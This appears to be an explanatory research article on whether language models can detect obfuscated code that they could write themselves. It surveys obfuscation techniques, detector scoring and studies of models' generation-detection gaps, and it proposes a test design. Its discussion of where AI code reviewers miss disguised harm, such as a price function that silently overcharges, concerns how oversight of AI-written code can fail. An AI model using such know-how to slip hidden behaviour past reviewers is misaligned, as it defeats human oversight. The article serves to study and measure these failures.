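# Can language models detect obfuscated code that they could write themselves?

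## What it takes to write, read and detect obfuscated code

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand. Software companies do it to stop competitors from copying their work, and malware authors do it to get past the people and tools that inspect code. Large language models can obfuscate code on request. Programmers and security teams also use these models to review code, which raises the question of whether a model can detect obfuscation that it could write itself.

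Later work builds on the formal definition in *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations*, by Collberg, Thomborson and Low, which compares a source program P with its transformed version P′. If P finishes normally, P′ must also finish and produce the same output. If P crashes or never stops, P′ may or may not stop. P′ only has to match what the user experiences of P, so it may run slower, and may even create files or send messages over the internet that P did not. A reviewer who confirms that P′ gives the right outputs therefore hasn't ruled out that it does something else as well. The only standard for difficulty given in course notes from the University of Arizona is that the result be harder to read than before.

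### Names, data and the order of execution

Here is a small function that works out the price of an order:

```python
def total_price(quantity, unit_price):
    shipping = 5
    return quantity * unit_price + shipping
```

And here is the same function after some light obfuscation:

```python
def f(a, b):
    c = 2 + 3
    return a * b + c
```

Both versions return 35 for three items at 10 each. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups obfuscation into three broad classes, as Collberg and colleagues do, and the second version contains examples of two of them. Layout obfuscation changes how the code looks on the page, including its names, comments and spacing. Data obfuscation changes how a program stores its values, as when 5 becomes 2 + 3, or text is split into fragments that the program joins later. Control-flow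 obfuscation changes the path that execution takes through the code. For example, it could add a branch to the price function, and the reader would have to work out that the branch never runs.

Collberg and colleagues grade a transformation by its potency (how much it confuses a human), its resilience (how well it withstands automatic tools that try to undo it) and its cost (how much time and memory it adds). They define potency as E(P′)/E(P) − 1, where E is some measure of a program's complexity. Suppose E counts arithmetic operators. The original function has two and the obfuscated one has three, so the potency is 3/2 − 1 = 0.5. The increase comes entirely from the sum, which any compiler would fold back into a 5. Formal complexity can be a poor measure of how hard code is to read. The renaming adds nothing to the score, yet it probably confuses a human reader more than the sum does, and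 no tool can restore the old names because the file no longer contains them.

Real obfuscation tools change code much more than this. *Large Language Models for Code Analysis* (Fang, Miao and colleagues, 2023) shows a "Hello World" function of a few lines next to a free obfuscator's output, a dense block of meaningless names and scrambled text.

### Why concealment is not proof of malice

A lot of legitimate code is deliberately hard to read. Collberg and colleagues had in mind a small developer who sells a program over the internet and cannot afford to sue a larger rival for copying the program's algorithms. Vendors of licensed software obfuscate for similar reasons, and to protect the code that checks for a valid licence. Copycats also take mini-games from the Chinese messaging app WeChat and move them to other platforms. *JSProtect* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an obfuscator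 meant to protect those games.

Web developers have another motive, which is to make pages load faster. They strip out spaces and comments and shorten names. This is called minification, and the result reads much like layout obfuscation. Skolka, Staicu and Pradel (2019), in *Anything to Hide?*, examined 967,149 scripts from the 100,000 most popular websites and found that 38% were minified or obfuscated. Most of these were only minified, and the more advanced obfuscation techniques appeared in under 1% of all scripts. Moog, Demmel and colleagues, in *Statically Detecting JavaScript Obfuscation and Minification Techniques in the Wild*, found that 8.7% of scripts in npm (a large public collection of JavaScript packages) were minified or obfuscated, compared with 68.6% of website scripts, which is near the top of the 29% to 73% range they found for malicious scripts.

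Heavier forms of obfuscation are some evidence that code is malicious. Moog and colleagues found that benign developers mostly use basic minification, whereas malware more often scrambles names and text. ITPro's *A quarter of all malicious JavaScript is obfuscated* reports on research in which at least 25% of malicious files used one of five known packing methods, while 0.5% of the top 20,000 websites used obfuscation. Obfuscation is therefore a reasonable cause to inspect code more closely, but it does not reliably show that the code is malicious.

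In February 2025, Microsoft removed Material Theme, a colour theme with nearly 4 million installations for its Visual Studio Code editor, and banned the developer, citing "heavily obfuscated code" as one reason. Two weeks later it restored the theme and apologised, according to SC World's *Microsoft restores VS Code theme flagged as malicious*. The developer blamed an outdated third-party component inside the obfuscated code and complained that nobody had asked to see the readable source. Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (June 2025) advises publishers to avoid obfuscation because readable code is much less likely to set off a false malware alarm.

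Automatic detectors can make the same error because of their training data. If most of the hostile examples are obfuscated and most of the harmless ones are not, a detector can score well by recognising obfuscation alone. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, showed a similar shortcut with Android apps. They trained detectors on harmless apps from Google's store and malware from Chinese app stores. The web address of Google's store was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app. When the malware also came from Google's store, one detector's hit rate fell from 96% to 85%, although its overall accuracy barely changed.

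### Four abilities

"Detecting obfuscated code" can mean several different things, and the price function is enough to separate them.

Writing obfuscated code means turning the first version into the second without changing the output. Anyone can test the result, at least roughly, by running both versions on the same inputs.

To test understanding, a model is given only the second version. If it understands the code, it can report that the code multiplies two numbers and adds five, and it might guess that this is a price plus a flat fee. Deobfuscation, which means recovering a readable version or accurately describing what the program does, is a form of understanding.

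Judging is deciding whether the result is harmful. If the shop has promised free delivery, the function overcharges every customer by 5, but nothing in its three lines shows this. A model can understand a function perfectly and still misjudge it if it doesn't know what the program is supposed to do.

The last ability is noticing a problem without any hint that one exists. For example, a model asked to make the checkout page faster would have to notice and mention the odd constant in the price function, which is one of forty functions in the file. Asking whether a file is malicious already hints at a problem, so a good score on that question is little evidence of what the model would bring up by itself. A model that says nothing during a routine review may also explain the same lines correctly once somebody points to them. And a reviewer can notice a block of code without understanding it,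 by flagging it because it is unreadable.

### Is writing easier than detecting?

There is a good case that obfuscated code is harder to review than to write. The writer has the readable program, knows what it does, and has to pick only one transformation. The reviewer sees only the result and must work out whether the code was changed at all, and if so, how. Moog and colleagues monitored ten techniques. If a writer can use any selection of those ten, there are 1,023 combinations, before counting the different ways of applying each technique. To be sure of what the code does, the reviewer may have to search for something like the original.

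Complexity theory partly supports this. Collberg and colleagues point to transformations that take polynomial time to apply but exponential time to undo, so the work of undoing them grows much faster than the program does. *Deobfuscation is in NP* (Appel, 2002) describes how one of Collberg's methods achieves this. The obfuscator adds a data structure to the program, along with queries about it whose answers determine which code runs. The obfuscator knows each answer in advance, but a reader who sees only the finished program faces a type of problem with no known efficient general solution.

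But Appel's paper is mainly an argument for the other side: checking an answer is often much easier than producing one. Write the obfuscated program as P = F(K, S), where F is the obfuscation method, S the source program and K a secret key that fixes the method's random choices. Appel assumes that the reader knows F, since methods leak sooner or later. Deobfuscation then takes four steps:

1. Guess a source program S.
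2. Guess a key K.
3. Compute F(K, S).
4. Check that the result equals P.

Once the guesses are made, the remaining steps are fast. This puts deobfuscation in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Many other questions about programs are much harder, because no algorithm can answer them in every case. But steps 1 and 2 contain all the difficulty of deobfuscation, and Appel concedes that the result does not lead directly to a practical tool.

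There are more down-to-earth reasons to think the reviewer's job is manageable. The reviewer doesn't need the original back, only a version clear enough to follow, and a single damning behaviour may be enough to reject a file. The writer has to keep everything working, which is harder than it sounds: Skolka and colleagues found that only about half of the code that came out of existing minifiers and obfuscators fully preserved the original behaviour. A reviewer with the right tools can also run the program and watch it. Appel suspected that debuggers, simulators and decompilers would defeat most obfuscation in practice. There is a theoretical limit on the writer's side too. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, proved that no method can turn every program into a "virtual black box" that gives away nothing except its inputs and outputs.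 (Their proof constructs special programs that always leak something. It doesn't follow that any particular malicious file is readable.)

Just telling whether code has been through an obfuscator can be very easy. Moog and colleagues trained a conventional classifier, far simpler than a language model, to sort scripts into regular, minified and obfuscated. It was 99.4% accurate on test files made with the same tools as its training files.

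How hard obfuscated code is to read depends on what the reviewer starts with. A reviewer who has both versions of the price function can confirm in seconds that they match, but one who has only the obfuscated version has to work out the original. A model that knows the common transformations should make better guesses, so there is reason to expect some of its skill at writing obfuscated code to help it read such code. However, it may not make those guesses unless asked.

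### When the key is missing

Encryption can make data impossible for anyone to read without the key. For example, a programmer could hide the shipping fee of 5 by adding a secret digit and keeping only the last digit of the sum. If the secret digit is 7, then 5 + 7 = 12 and the file contains a 2. A reader who knows the method still learns nothing about the fee, since every fee from 0 to 9 fits the 2 equally well, each with a different secret digit. Everyday ciphers have keys much shorter than the data they protect, so a reader could in principle try every key, but there are far too many to try. Appel notes that cryptographers require a cipher to stay secure even when the adversary knows the method.

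When a model fails to read a properly encrypted file without the key, the failure is not evidence that the model lacks knowledge. The best human analyst would also fail, and so would the model that wrote the file if it no longer had the key.

A computer has to decrypt an encrypted program's instructions before it can execute them. Collberg and colleagues point out that if this happens in ordinary software rather than in protected hardware, someone can always intercept the decrypted code. If the key is in the file, a capable reader has all the information needed to decrypt the code. If the key arrives from elsewhere only when the program runs, a reviewer can still be expected to report that the file decrypts something and executes it. That case fairly tests whether a reviewer notices hidden code, but not whether they understand it.

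### Scoring a detector

A detector can miss bad items or flag harmless ones, so evaluating it takes at least two numbers. The hit rate is the share of bad items that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Neither number is enough on its own, since a detector that flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. Accuracy is also misleading when bad items are rare. If 1 file in 1,000 is bad, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time.

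Many detectors give each file a score and flag those above a threshold the user chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more hostile files but also flags more harmless ones. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random hostile file scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two hostile files score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the hostile file scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75.

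None of these measures takes account of how rare the bad items are, and in practice that can matter more than anything else. Suppose 1 file in 1,000 is hostile, and a detector has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Over 100,000 files it produces the following:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 89,910 | 99,900 |
| Total | 10,050 | 89,950 | 100,000 |

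Only 60 of the 10,050 flags are right, or about 0.6%. Statisticians call this share the precision. With p for the proportion of hostile files, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives it directly:

precision = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f) = 0.0006 / (0.0006 + 0.0999) ≈ 0.006

Raising the hit rate from 60% to 100% would lift the precision only to about 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 0.1%, with the hit rate still at 60%, would lift it to about 38%.

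In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson reaches the same conclusion about systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. He imagines a small site with a million log records a day, 20 of which come from real intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Axelsson also cites research on operators in power stations and factories, which suggests that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Arp and colleagues show that detectors that look excellent can have this problem too. In their example, a detector has a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, but with one attack for every 100 harmless events, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones. They recommend reporting precision together with the hit rate, and looking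 at the curve behind the AUROC only where false alarms are few enough to handle.

A flag from the detector in the table is still useful because it raises the chance that a file is hostile from 0.1% to 0.6%, which may be enough to decide which files get a second check that takes more work. Microsoft works in stages like this in its extension marketplace, where engineers examine packages that some of the automatic checks have flagged. In the first months of 2025 it reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code and removed 110 of them, so most of the extensions that reached this stage were malicious. A detector's flags can also look more reliable in testing if the test set has a large share of hostile files. On a set where half of the files are hostile, the detector with 60% hits and 10% false alarms would be right in about 86% of its flags.

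## How researchers measure whether a model recognises what it can produce

A model that can obfuscate the price function may not recognise the result when it sees it later. A model's generation-detection gap is the difference between how well it produces something and how well it recognises the same thing, and either ability can be the stronger one. Most methods for measuring this gap come from research on summaries, arithmetic and general knowledge, where the writer usually had no reason to hide anything. Some of these methods work for code almost unchanged, but others become less meaningful when the writer is trying to make the output hard to read.

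### Putting writing, judging and explaining on one scale

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compared three abilities in OpenAI's models of the time: generating an answer (G), discriminating, which means deciding whether an answer has a flaw (D), and critiquing, which means putting the flaw into words (C). The quality of an answer and the accuracy of a yes-or-no verdict are different kinds of quantity, so the researchers converted all three abilities into answer quality:

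- G is the average quality of a single answer.
- D is the average quality when the model writes N answers and its own verdicts pick the best one.
- C is the average quality when the model writes a critique of each of the N answers, and a human's view of how serious each critique is decides which answer to keep.

The gap D − G measures how well a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones, and the gap D − C measures how much better it is at recognising that an answer is bad than at explaining why.

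Suppose that 60% of a model's attempts to obfuscate a function still run correctly, and that the model makes two attempts at each function. If its verdicts are no better than chance, the attempt it picks will work 60% of the time. A perfect judge fails only when both attempts are broken, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so its picks work 84% of the time. D therefore falls between 60% and 84%, unless the verdicts are worse than chance. The method compares attempts at the same function, so knowing which functions are hard to obfuscate doesn't help the model.

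Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned five models of varying capability to write summaries of passages focused on a given topic. They also ran four artificial tasks (addition, logic puzzles, alphabetical sorting and reading comprehension). With two answers per question, discrimination (D) and critique (C) both scored higher than generation (G), except where a model could not do the task at all. D scored higher than C on summaries and logic puzzles, but lower on addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, D's lead over C stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest. The researchers took this to suggest that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not express in critiques.

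However, a model can reach the right verdict without knowing what the flaw is. The researchers point out that it could recognise a particular human labeller's writing style and guess that this person's summaries tend to be poor. The comparison is also biased in favour of C. A human checks each critique, so the model can guess at flaws and leave the human to throw out the bad guesses. The researchers suspect this is why C came out ahead on some of the simple tasks.

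The distinction between D and C also applies to code. A model might flag the obfuscated price function without being able to say that it adds 5 to every order. It could do this from style alone, because one-letter names are enough to make a function look odd. The link between quality and detection does not carry over, because a good summary has few flaws to find, whereas a well-obfuscated function is hard to understand by design. As a model gets better at obfuscating code, its own code therefore becomes harder for it to review.

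Saunders and colleagues saw a mild form of this. Their stronger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, although the models' skill at criticising their own summaries grew faster. They also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other readers found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with a model's critiques. So a model from 2022 could already help people find flaws that a human had hidden, at least in prose.

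### Checking whether a model agrees with itself

In September 2023, ChatGPT gave 15 as the answer to 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, turned this kind of contradiction into a score. They put a question to a model (the generator query), then show the same model its own answer and ask whether it is correct (the validator query). The obvious score for each question is

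c = 1 if the validator says yes, and 0 if it says no.

If consistency were simply the average of c over many questions, a model that says yes to everything would score 100%. Li and colleagues prevent this by adding randomness, in one of two ways depending on the task.

In the first, a coin flip r decides what the generator has to write. If r = 1 the prompt asks for a correct answer, and if r = −1 it asks for an incorrect one. The validator's reply v is 1 for "true" and −1 for "false", and the score becomes

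c = 1 if r = v, and 0 otherwise.

In the second setup, the validator sees the generated answer next to an alternative and picks the better one. The coin flip now decides which comes first, and the formula stays the same. In both setups, a model that always gives the same reply scores about 50%.

In June 2023, GPT-3.5 averaged 79.1%, text-davinci-003 77.0%, GPT-4 75.8% and the open model Alpaca-30B 59.9%. Scores varied widely between tasks. GPT-4 reached 95.3% on general-knowledge questions but only 52.0%, barely above chance, on a task where it had to stay in character as someone whose beliefs conflicted with the request.

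A model that says 7 + 8 is 16, and confirms it when asked, is consistent but inaccurate. When the generator's and validator's replies conflict, the score doesn't show which one caused the conflict. The validator may have misjudged the answer, or the generator may have written a right answer when asked for a wrong one.

*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) defines consistency more strictly. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the generator gives response y to prompt x. The model is consistent if p(y | x) > 0 for exactly those responses that its validator accepts. The definition doesn't ask the probabilities themselves to match, because a generator has to divide its probability among all the correct responses. This matters for code. There are countless ways to obfuscate the price function, so a model will produce any particular version very rarely, and the low probability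 is no sign that the model thinks the version is wrong. (RankAlign, a training method, works with how the generator and the validator rank candidate answers.)

Li and colleagues also tried to reduce the inconsistency through training. They had Alpaca-30B produce pairs of generator and validator replies, discarded the inconsistent pairs, trained the model on the rest, and repeated the process with the newly trained model. After three rounds, average consistency had risen from 65.1% to 94.1%. (The starting figure is higher than 59.9% because the model now reasoned step by step on the arithmetic tasks.) Training on all the pairs, including the inconsistent ones, left consistency at 63.4%. The model's answers also improved by about 14% on average, and its verdicts by 6.5%, although it was never told which answers were right. The likely reason is that a reply is more often correct when the generator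 and validator agree. This depends on the model already being right fairly often. The smaller Alpaca-7B also became more consistent, but not always more accurate.

The first of the two fixes suits code well. A tester could randomly ask the model for either an honest price function or one that overcharges, and later ask it which kind the function is. Running the function would show whether the model had followed the instruction when writing it, so a mismatch between the instruction and the model's later answer would no longer be ambiguous. Showing two versions side by side is less realistic, because reviewers are rarely given a pair of files and told that one is bad. Both methods also tell the model which property to look for, so they test whether it can judge that property when asked, not whether it would notice it unprompted.

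### Choosing between answers and answering questions

A model's scores are easier to interpret next to a person's. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, propose that generating comes more easily to models than understanding, whereas for people it is usually the other way round. With g for performance at generating, u for performance at understanding, and t for the task, their hypothesis is

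g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

A person who writes as well as the model will understand the material better than the model does, by more than a reasonably large margin ε.

"The Generative AI Paradox" measures understanding in two ways. In the selective test, a model first answers a question freely and then picks the right answer to the same question from a list. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than people at writing answers but worse at picking them, and on 7 of those 10 both models did. When GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of a news article, it scored 100% if the wrong summaries were about something else and 19% if they were wrong in subtle ways. People stayed accurate with both kinds.

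In the interrogative test, researchers ask a model questions about text it has just written. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story mentions only one design. Paid online workers answered questions about the models' texts more accurately than the models did.

The hypothesis is about how models compare with people, so it can hold even if a model understands better than it generates. This is roughly what happened in the image experiments, where the models chose pictures more accurately than they produced them, but less accurately than people chose them. The title makes the result sound more absolute than it is.

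Questions about a model's own output work well for code because many of them have answers that anyone can check. For example, a tester could ask what the obfuscated price function returns for three items at 10 each, then run it and get 35. The wrong options offered in a question affect the score, and the clean samples in a test set can do the same. If all the clean samples are tidy textbook functions, a model can easily pick out the obfuscated ones, and its score is weak evidence of how it would do on harder cases.

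The human baseline is less useful for obfuscated code. West and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that people can answer simple questions about their own writing almost perfectly. That assumption is reasonable for a story, but a programmer who runs a file through an obfuscator may be unable to read the result. A model that cannot read its own obfuscated code may therefore do no worse than a person would.

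### Knowing what a concept means and using it

Testers could also ask a model to explain control-flow obfuscation, and take a good explanation as evidence that it would recognise an example. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is risky. A teacher can usually assume that a student who defines a concept correctly can also use it, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Models may misunderstand concepts in other ways, so a model that gives a correct definition may still be unable to use the concept.

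Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person can get entirely right only if their interpretation is f*. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the whole keystone correctly but its f differs from f* on some other example.

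Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether seven models (Llama-3.3, Claude-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) could apply concepts they could define, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, generate new ones and edit existing ones. The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that the model got wrong. For classification, they doubled this share so that a rate of 1 means guessing.

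| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

The doubling affects any comparison of production with recognition. Models did worst at classifying by the published rate, but they made the fewest errors there in plain percentages. Neither comparison is quite fair, because guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the writing tasks. The results show that a good definition is weak evidence of being able to use a concept, but not that models write better than they recognise.

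One objection is that a single definition is too easy a keystone, and that a teacher would also want to see a few worked examples. When the researchers also required several correct classifications first, performance on further questions improved only modestly.

They also had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then judge it in a separate query, much like Li and colleagues' coin-flip method. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and o3-mini in about 1.5%. (The published scores are again twice as high.) Gemini-2.0 did so in only about 4.5% of cases, even though its classification error rate was fairly typical. Its mistakes seem to have been mostly consistent, and a consistency score cannot detect consistent mistakes.

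In another test, models wrote and answered new questions related to benchmark questions they had answered correctly, then graded their own answers. Gemini-2.0's grades were wrong or contradicted its answers about 43% of the time. The same model can look coherent or incoherent depending on what it judges, so a figure from poetry or game theory cannot be used as an estimate for code.

Tests on code should use actual samples rather than questions about techniques. A computer can check much of a model's answer about code, which is an advantage over slant rhymes and cognitive biases. However, the examples in this research were not disguised, and recognising disguised examples is a different task.

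### When checking runs ahead of producing

More recent work finds a gap in the opposite direction. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked whether models can confirm facts they cannot produce. They distinguish this factual gap from a computational gap, where finding a solution takes more work than checking it, and an aesthetic gap, as when a reader recognises great prose but cannot write it.

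They score production, U_G, as the probability that the model gives the right answer. If α is the proportion of wrong claims among those that users ask the model to check, the score for checking is

U_V = (1 − α) · P(accepts a right claim) + α · P(rejects a wrong claim)

When only 10% of claims are wrong, a model that accepts everything has a U_V of 0.9, so the researchers subtract what this kind of blanket reply would earn:

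U_V′ = U_V − max(α, 1 − α)

The researchers trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, to control what the models had seen. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. With enough training the gap usually closed, though it never did for one small model. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the old facts collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly. Models are therefore better at confirming a fact than producing it only after moderate exposure, since with too little they can do neither and with plenty they can do both.

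Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 with real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 (with little reasoning) produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If Alice asks the model to confirm the right score of such a game and Bob asks it to confirm a wrong one, it confirms only Alice's in 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of cases, only Bob's in 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4%, and both in about 10%.

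The models in the controlled experiments were especially prone to agreeing with both sides after a fact had changed. They produced the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well. A code test that only checks whether a model accepts a true description of a function could miss the same kind of error, so it should also offer a plausible false description.

It is less clear that the middle range exists for obfuscated code. Reading such code is mostly a computational problem, and these experiments deliberately left out anything that takes several steps of reasoning. Recognising a well-known obfuscation technique may be closer to recalling a fact. If so, a model might recognise a moderately common technique without being able to apply it, and might do both for techniques that are very common in its training data. This is only a guess, because the experiments did not include code.

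### A correct verdict with the wrong diagnosis

Code can contain many things to object to, so a reviewer can reject a bad file because of something harmless in it. This still counts as a success in a test that checks only whether the file was accepted or rejected. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code base.

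In one real case, a change let users resume a saved session by supplying its identifier, but the program never checked that the session belonged to the user's project, so someone in one project could open another project's data. An automated reviewer blocked the change, but the issue it reported was how a web page displayed secrets. Fixing the reported issue would have left the session flaw in place.

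Chen and colleagues give each review of a vulnerable change three marks, each 0 or 1. V is 1 if the reviewer blocks the change. I is 1 if the review identifies the vulnerability that makes the change unsafe. E is 1 if it also backs this up with the right evidence from the code. A review earns full credit only if it gets all three:

A = V ∧ I ∧ E

They compared CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, with PRGuard, a system of their own, running on the model DeepSeek v4-pro. On 31 vulnerable changes, the results were as follows:

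| | Blocked (V) | Identified (I) | Full credit (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | 24 | 16 | 16 |
| PRGuard | 22 | 22 | 19 |

CodeRabbit looks slightly better than PRGuard on verdicts but clearly worse on diagnoses. It missed the real problem in 8 of the 24 changes it blocked. The difference was greatest in the 14 changes where the vulnerability was a missing check, which leaves no bad line to point to. Both systems blocked 9 of these changes, but CodeRabbit identified the vulnerability in only 3 and PRGuard in 9.

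PRGuard, running on GPT-5.5, had originally discovered 12 of the 31 vulnerabilities, and the researchers warn that this makes the selection unrepresentative. On those 12, 6 of CodeRabbit's 10 blocks were based on the wrong problem. On the other 19, only 2 of its 14 blocks were, and it earned full credit 12 times to PRGuard's 9. The results show that a system can reach the right verdict on real software with the wrong diagnosis, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens or which system is better.

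A model can also identify a vulnerability but fail to block the change. In a set of 37 changes that each removed a protection, PRGuard with GPT-5.5 identified every vulnerability but blocked only 26 of the changes. Scoring by verdict alone would have counted the other 11 as failures to recognise the vulnerability.

This research is already about code, so it needs little adapting to this question, but the code was readable and the reviewer had not written it. Obfuscation would probably make false diagnoses more common, because it gives the reviewer an easy complaint. Suppose the shop has promised free delivery, but the price function adds an extra 5. A reviewer could reject the function for its meaningless names, and a programmer could respond by restoring sensible names and leaving the extra 5 in place.

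### What a hint changes

Most of these tests tell the model what to look for, and a hint can raise the hit rate in two ways. It can help the model tell bad code from good, or it can make the model readier to flag anything. The false-alarm rate helps to separate the two. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a model reviews disguised samples that it wrote itself, mixed with clean ones:

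| | Disguised samples flagged | Clean samples flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a hint | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| With a hint | 80% | 30% | 50 points |

Someone who looked only at the first column would conclude that the model had known about a fifth of the samples all along and needed only a reminder. But the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate is 50 points both times. On this measure, the hint bought only readiness to flag. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 10%, the difference would have grown to 70 points, and the hint would have made the model better at telling the two kinds of code apart. (When right and wrong claims are equally common, the corrected score of Davidson and colleagues is exactly half of this difference, with wrong claims as the bad items.)

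Without the hint, the model has the same rates as the earlier detector, which caught 60 of 100 hostile files and raised 9,990 false alarms. With the hint, it would catch 80 and raise 29,970. It would raise about 1,000 more false alarms for each additional hostile file it caught, which might be acceptable for a bank but not for a volunteer project.

Subtracting the two rates is a crude measure, and it doesn't prove that the extra flags are random. Suppose the hinted model keeps all its earlier flags and adds 20 of the 40 disguised samples it had missed, but only 20 of the 90 clean ones it had passed. The new flags then pick out disguised samples better than chance would. The model may have been able to distinguish these samples equally well without the hint, but had a higher threshold for flagging them. To check, a tester can ask for a suspicion score from 0 to 100 with and without the hint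 and compare the AUROC. If the AUROC is unchanged, the hint has probably just lowered the threshold.

Davidson and colleagues observed a shift like this when they let OpenAI's models reason for longer. The models became more likely to accept both true and false claims, and their overall score for checking hardly changed. A test that used only true claims would have shown an improvement.

### What a direct test needs

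A test of whether a model can detect obfuscated code that it could write itself has to use the same version of the model to write the code and to review it. If a different model reviews the code, it may miss the obfuscation only because it never learned the technique. The review should take place in a new conversation, so that the model cannot see what it was asked to write. Including some code from other models is also useful, because a model may treat its own code differently.

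The samples also have to work. Skolka and colleagues found that obfuscation often breaks code, and a reviewer might notice a sample because it is broken rather than because it is obfuscated. Testers should run every sample before and after obfuscation, discard the failures, and report how many there were. They need that number to compare how well the model writes obfuscated code with how well it detects it.

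Each sample needs clean code to match, of similar length and purpose. So that a model cannot score well by reacting to obfuscation alone, the test set should have all four combinations:

| | Readable | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Should pass | Should pass, though the reviewer may remark that it is hard to read |
| Harmful | Should be flagged for the harm | Should be flagged for the harm |

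A model that misses the harm even in readable code has trouble judging harm. If it catches the harm there but misses it after obfuscation, it more likely has trouble understanding the code. If it flags harmless obfuscated code as harmful, it may be catching the harmful samples more because of how the code looks than because of what it does. For the same reason, graders should record what the reviewer says is wrong, as Chen and colleagues do, not just whether it flags the code.

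Every sample should then be reviewed at least twice, in separate conversations. In one, the tester gives the model an ordinary job, such as making the checkout page faster, and checks whether it mentions the problem. In the other, the prompt warns that the file may be hiding something. The clean samples need both reviews too, because a higher hit rate under the warning means little until the tester knows whether false alarms also increased.

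## How well models understand obfuscated code

In 2023, Fang and colleagues took 100 winning programs from a contest for the most confusing C code, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to deobfuscate them, and tried to compile and run the results. GPT-4 wrote new code for 76 of the programs. Of these rewrites, 19 compiled and 4 produced the right output. The older GPT-3.5 did slightly better, with 8 rewrites that produced the right output. GPT-4 more often gave no rewrite and responded that the code was obfuscated and would take an expert a lot of work.

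GPT-4 was much better at explaining obfuscated code than at rewriting it. When the researchers put ordinary JavaScript through automatic obfuscators and asked what it did, GPT-4 was right 87% of the time, compared with 97% for readable code in three languages. The gap between 4% for rewriting and 87% for explaining also reflects a difference in the code, since the contest entries were handmade puzzles. An explanation can also be broadly right despite missing a detail, while one wrong detail can stop a program from compiling. GPT-4 also graded its own explanations of the obfuscated code, by comparing each one with a description of the original.

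Later benchmarks also give the model an explicit task, such as rewriting the code or predicting its output, so it doesn't have to notice anything unprompted. In all of them, a person or a conventional tool obfuscated the code. They therefore measure how well a model reads obfuscated code, but not whether it writes such code better than it reads it.

### Rewriting JavaScript

In *JsDeObsBench*, Chen, Jin and Lin (2025) built a much larger test that a computer can mark. They started with 1,298 JavaScript solutions to programming puzzles, each with inputs and known correct outputs. They then used a popular obfuscator to apply seven transformations, alone or in combination, which produced 36,260 obfuscated programs. The mildest transformation was minification without shortening names. The others included scrambling names, hiding text and flattening the control flow, which means cutting the code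 into pieces and adding a central switch that selects which piece runs next.

A model's rewrite had to be valid JavaScript and then pass the original program's tests. The researchers also measured how much simpler it was than the obfuscated version:

S = 1 − L(rewrite) / L(obfuscated)

Here L is the number of operators, names and values in the code. A rewrite that cuts 200 of these to 120 has an S of 0.4. The average results for single transformations were as follows:

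| | Runs correctly | Simplification (S) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 93.4% | 0.38 |
| Codestral | 84.2% | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 64.3% | 0.27 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 60.1% | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% | 0.20 |
| Mixtral | 30.0% | 0.25 |
| JS-deobfuscator (conventional tool) | 84.0% | 0.02 |
| Synchrony (conventional tool) | 83.5% | 0.22 |

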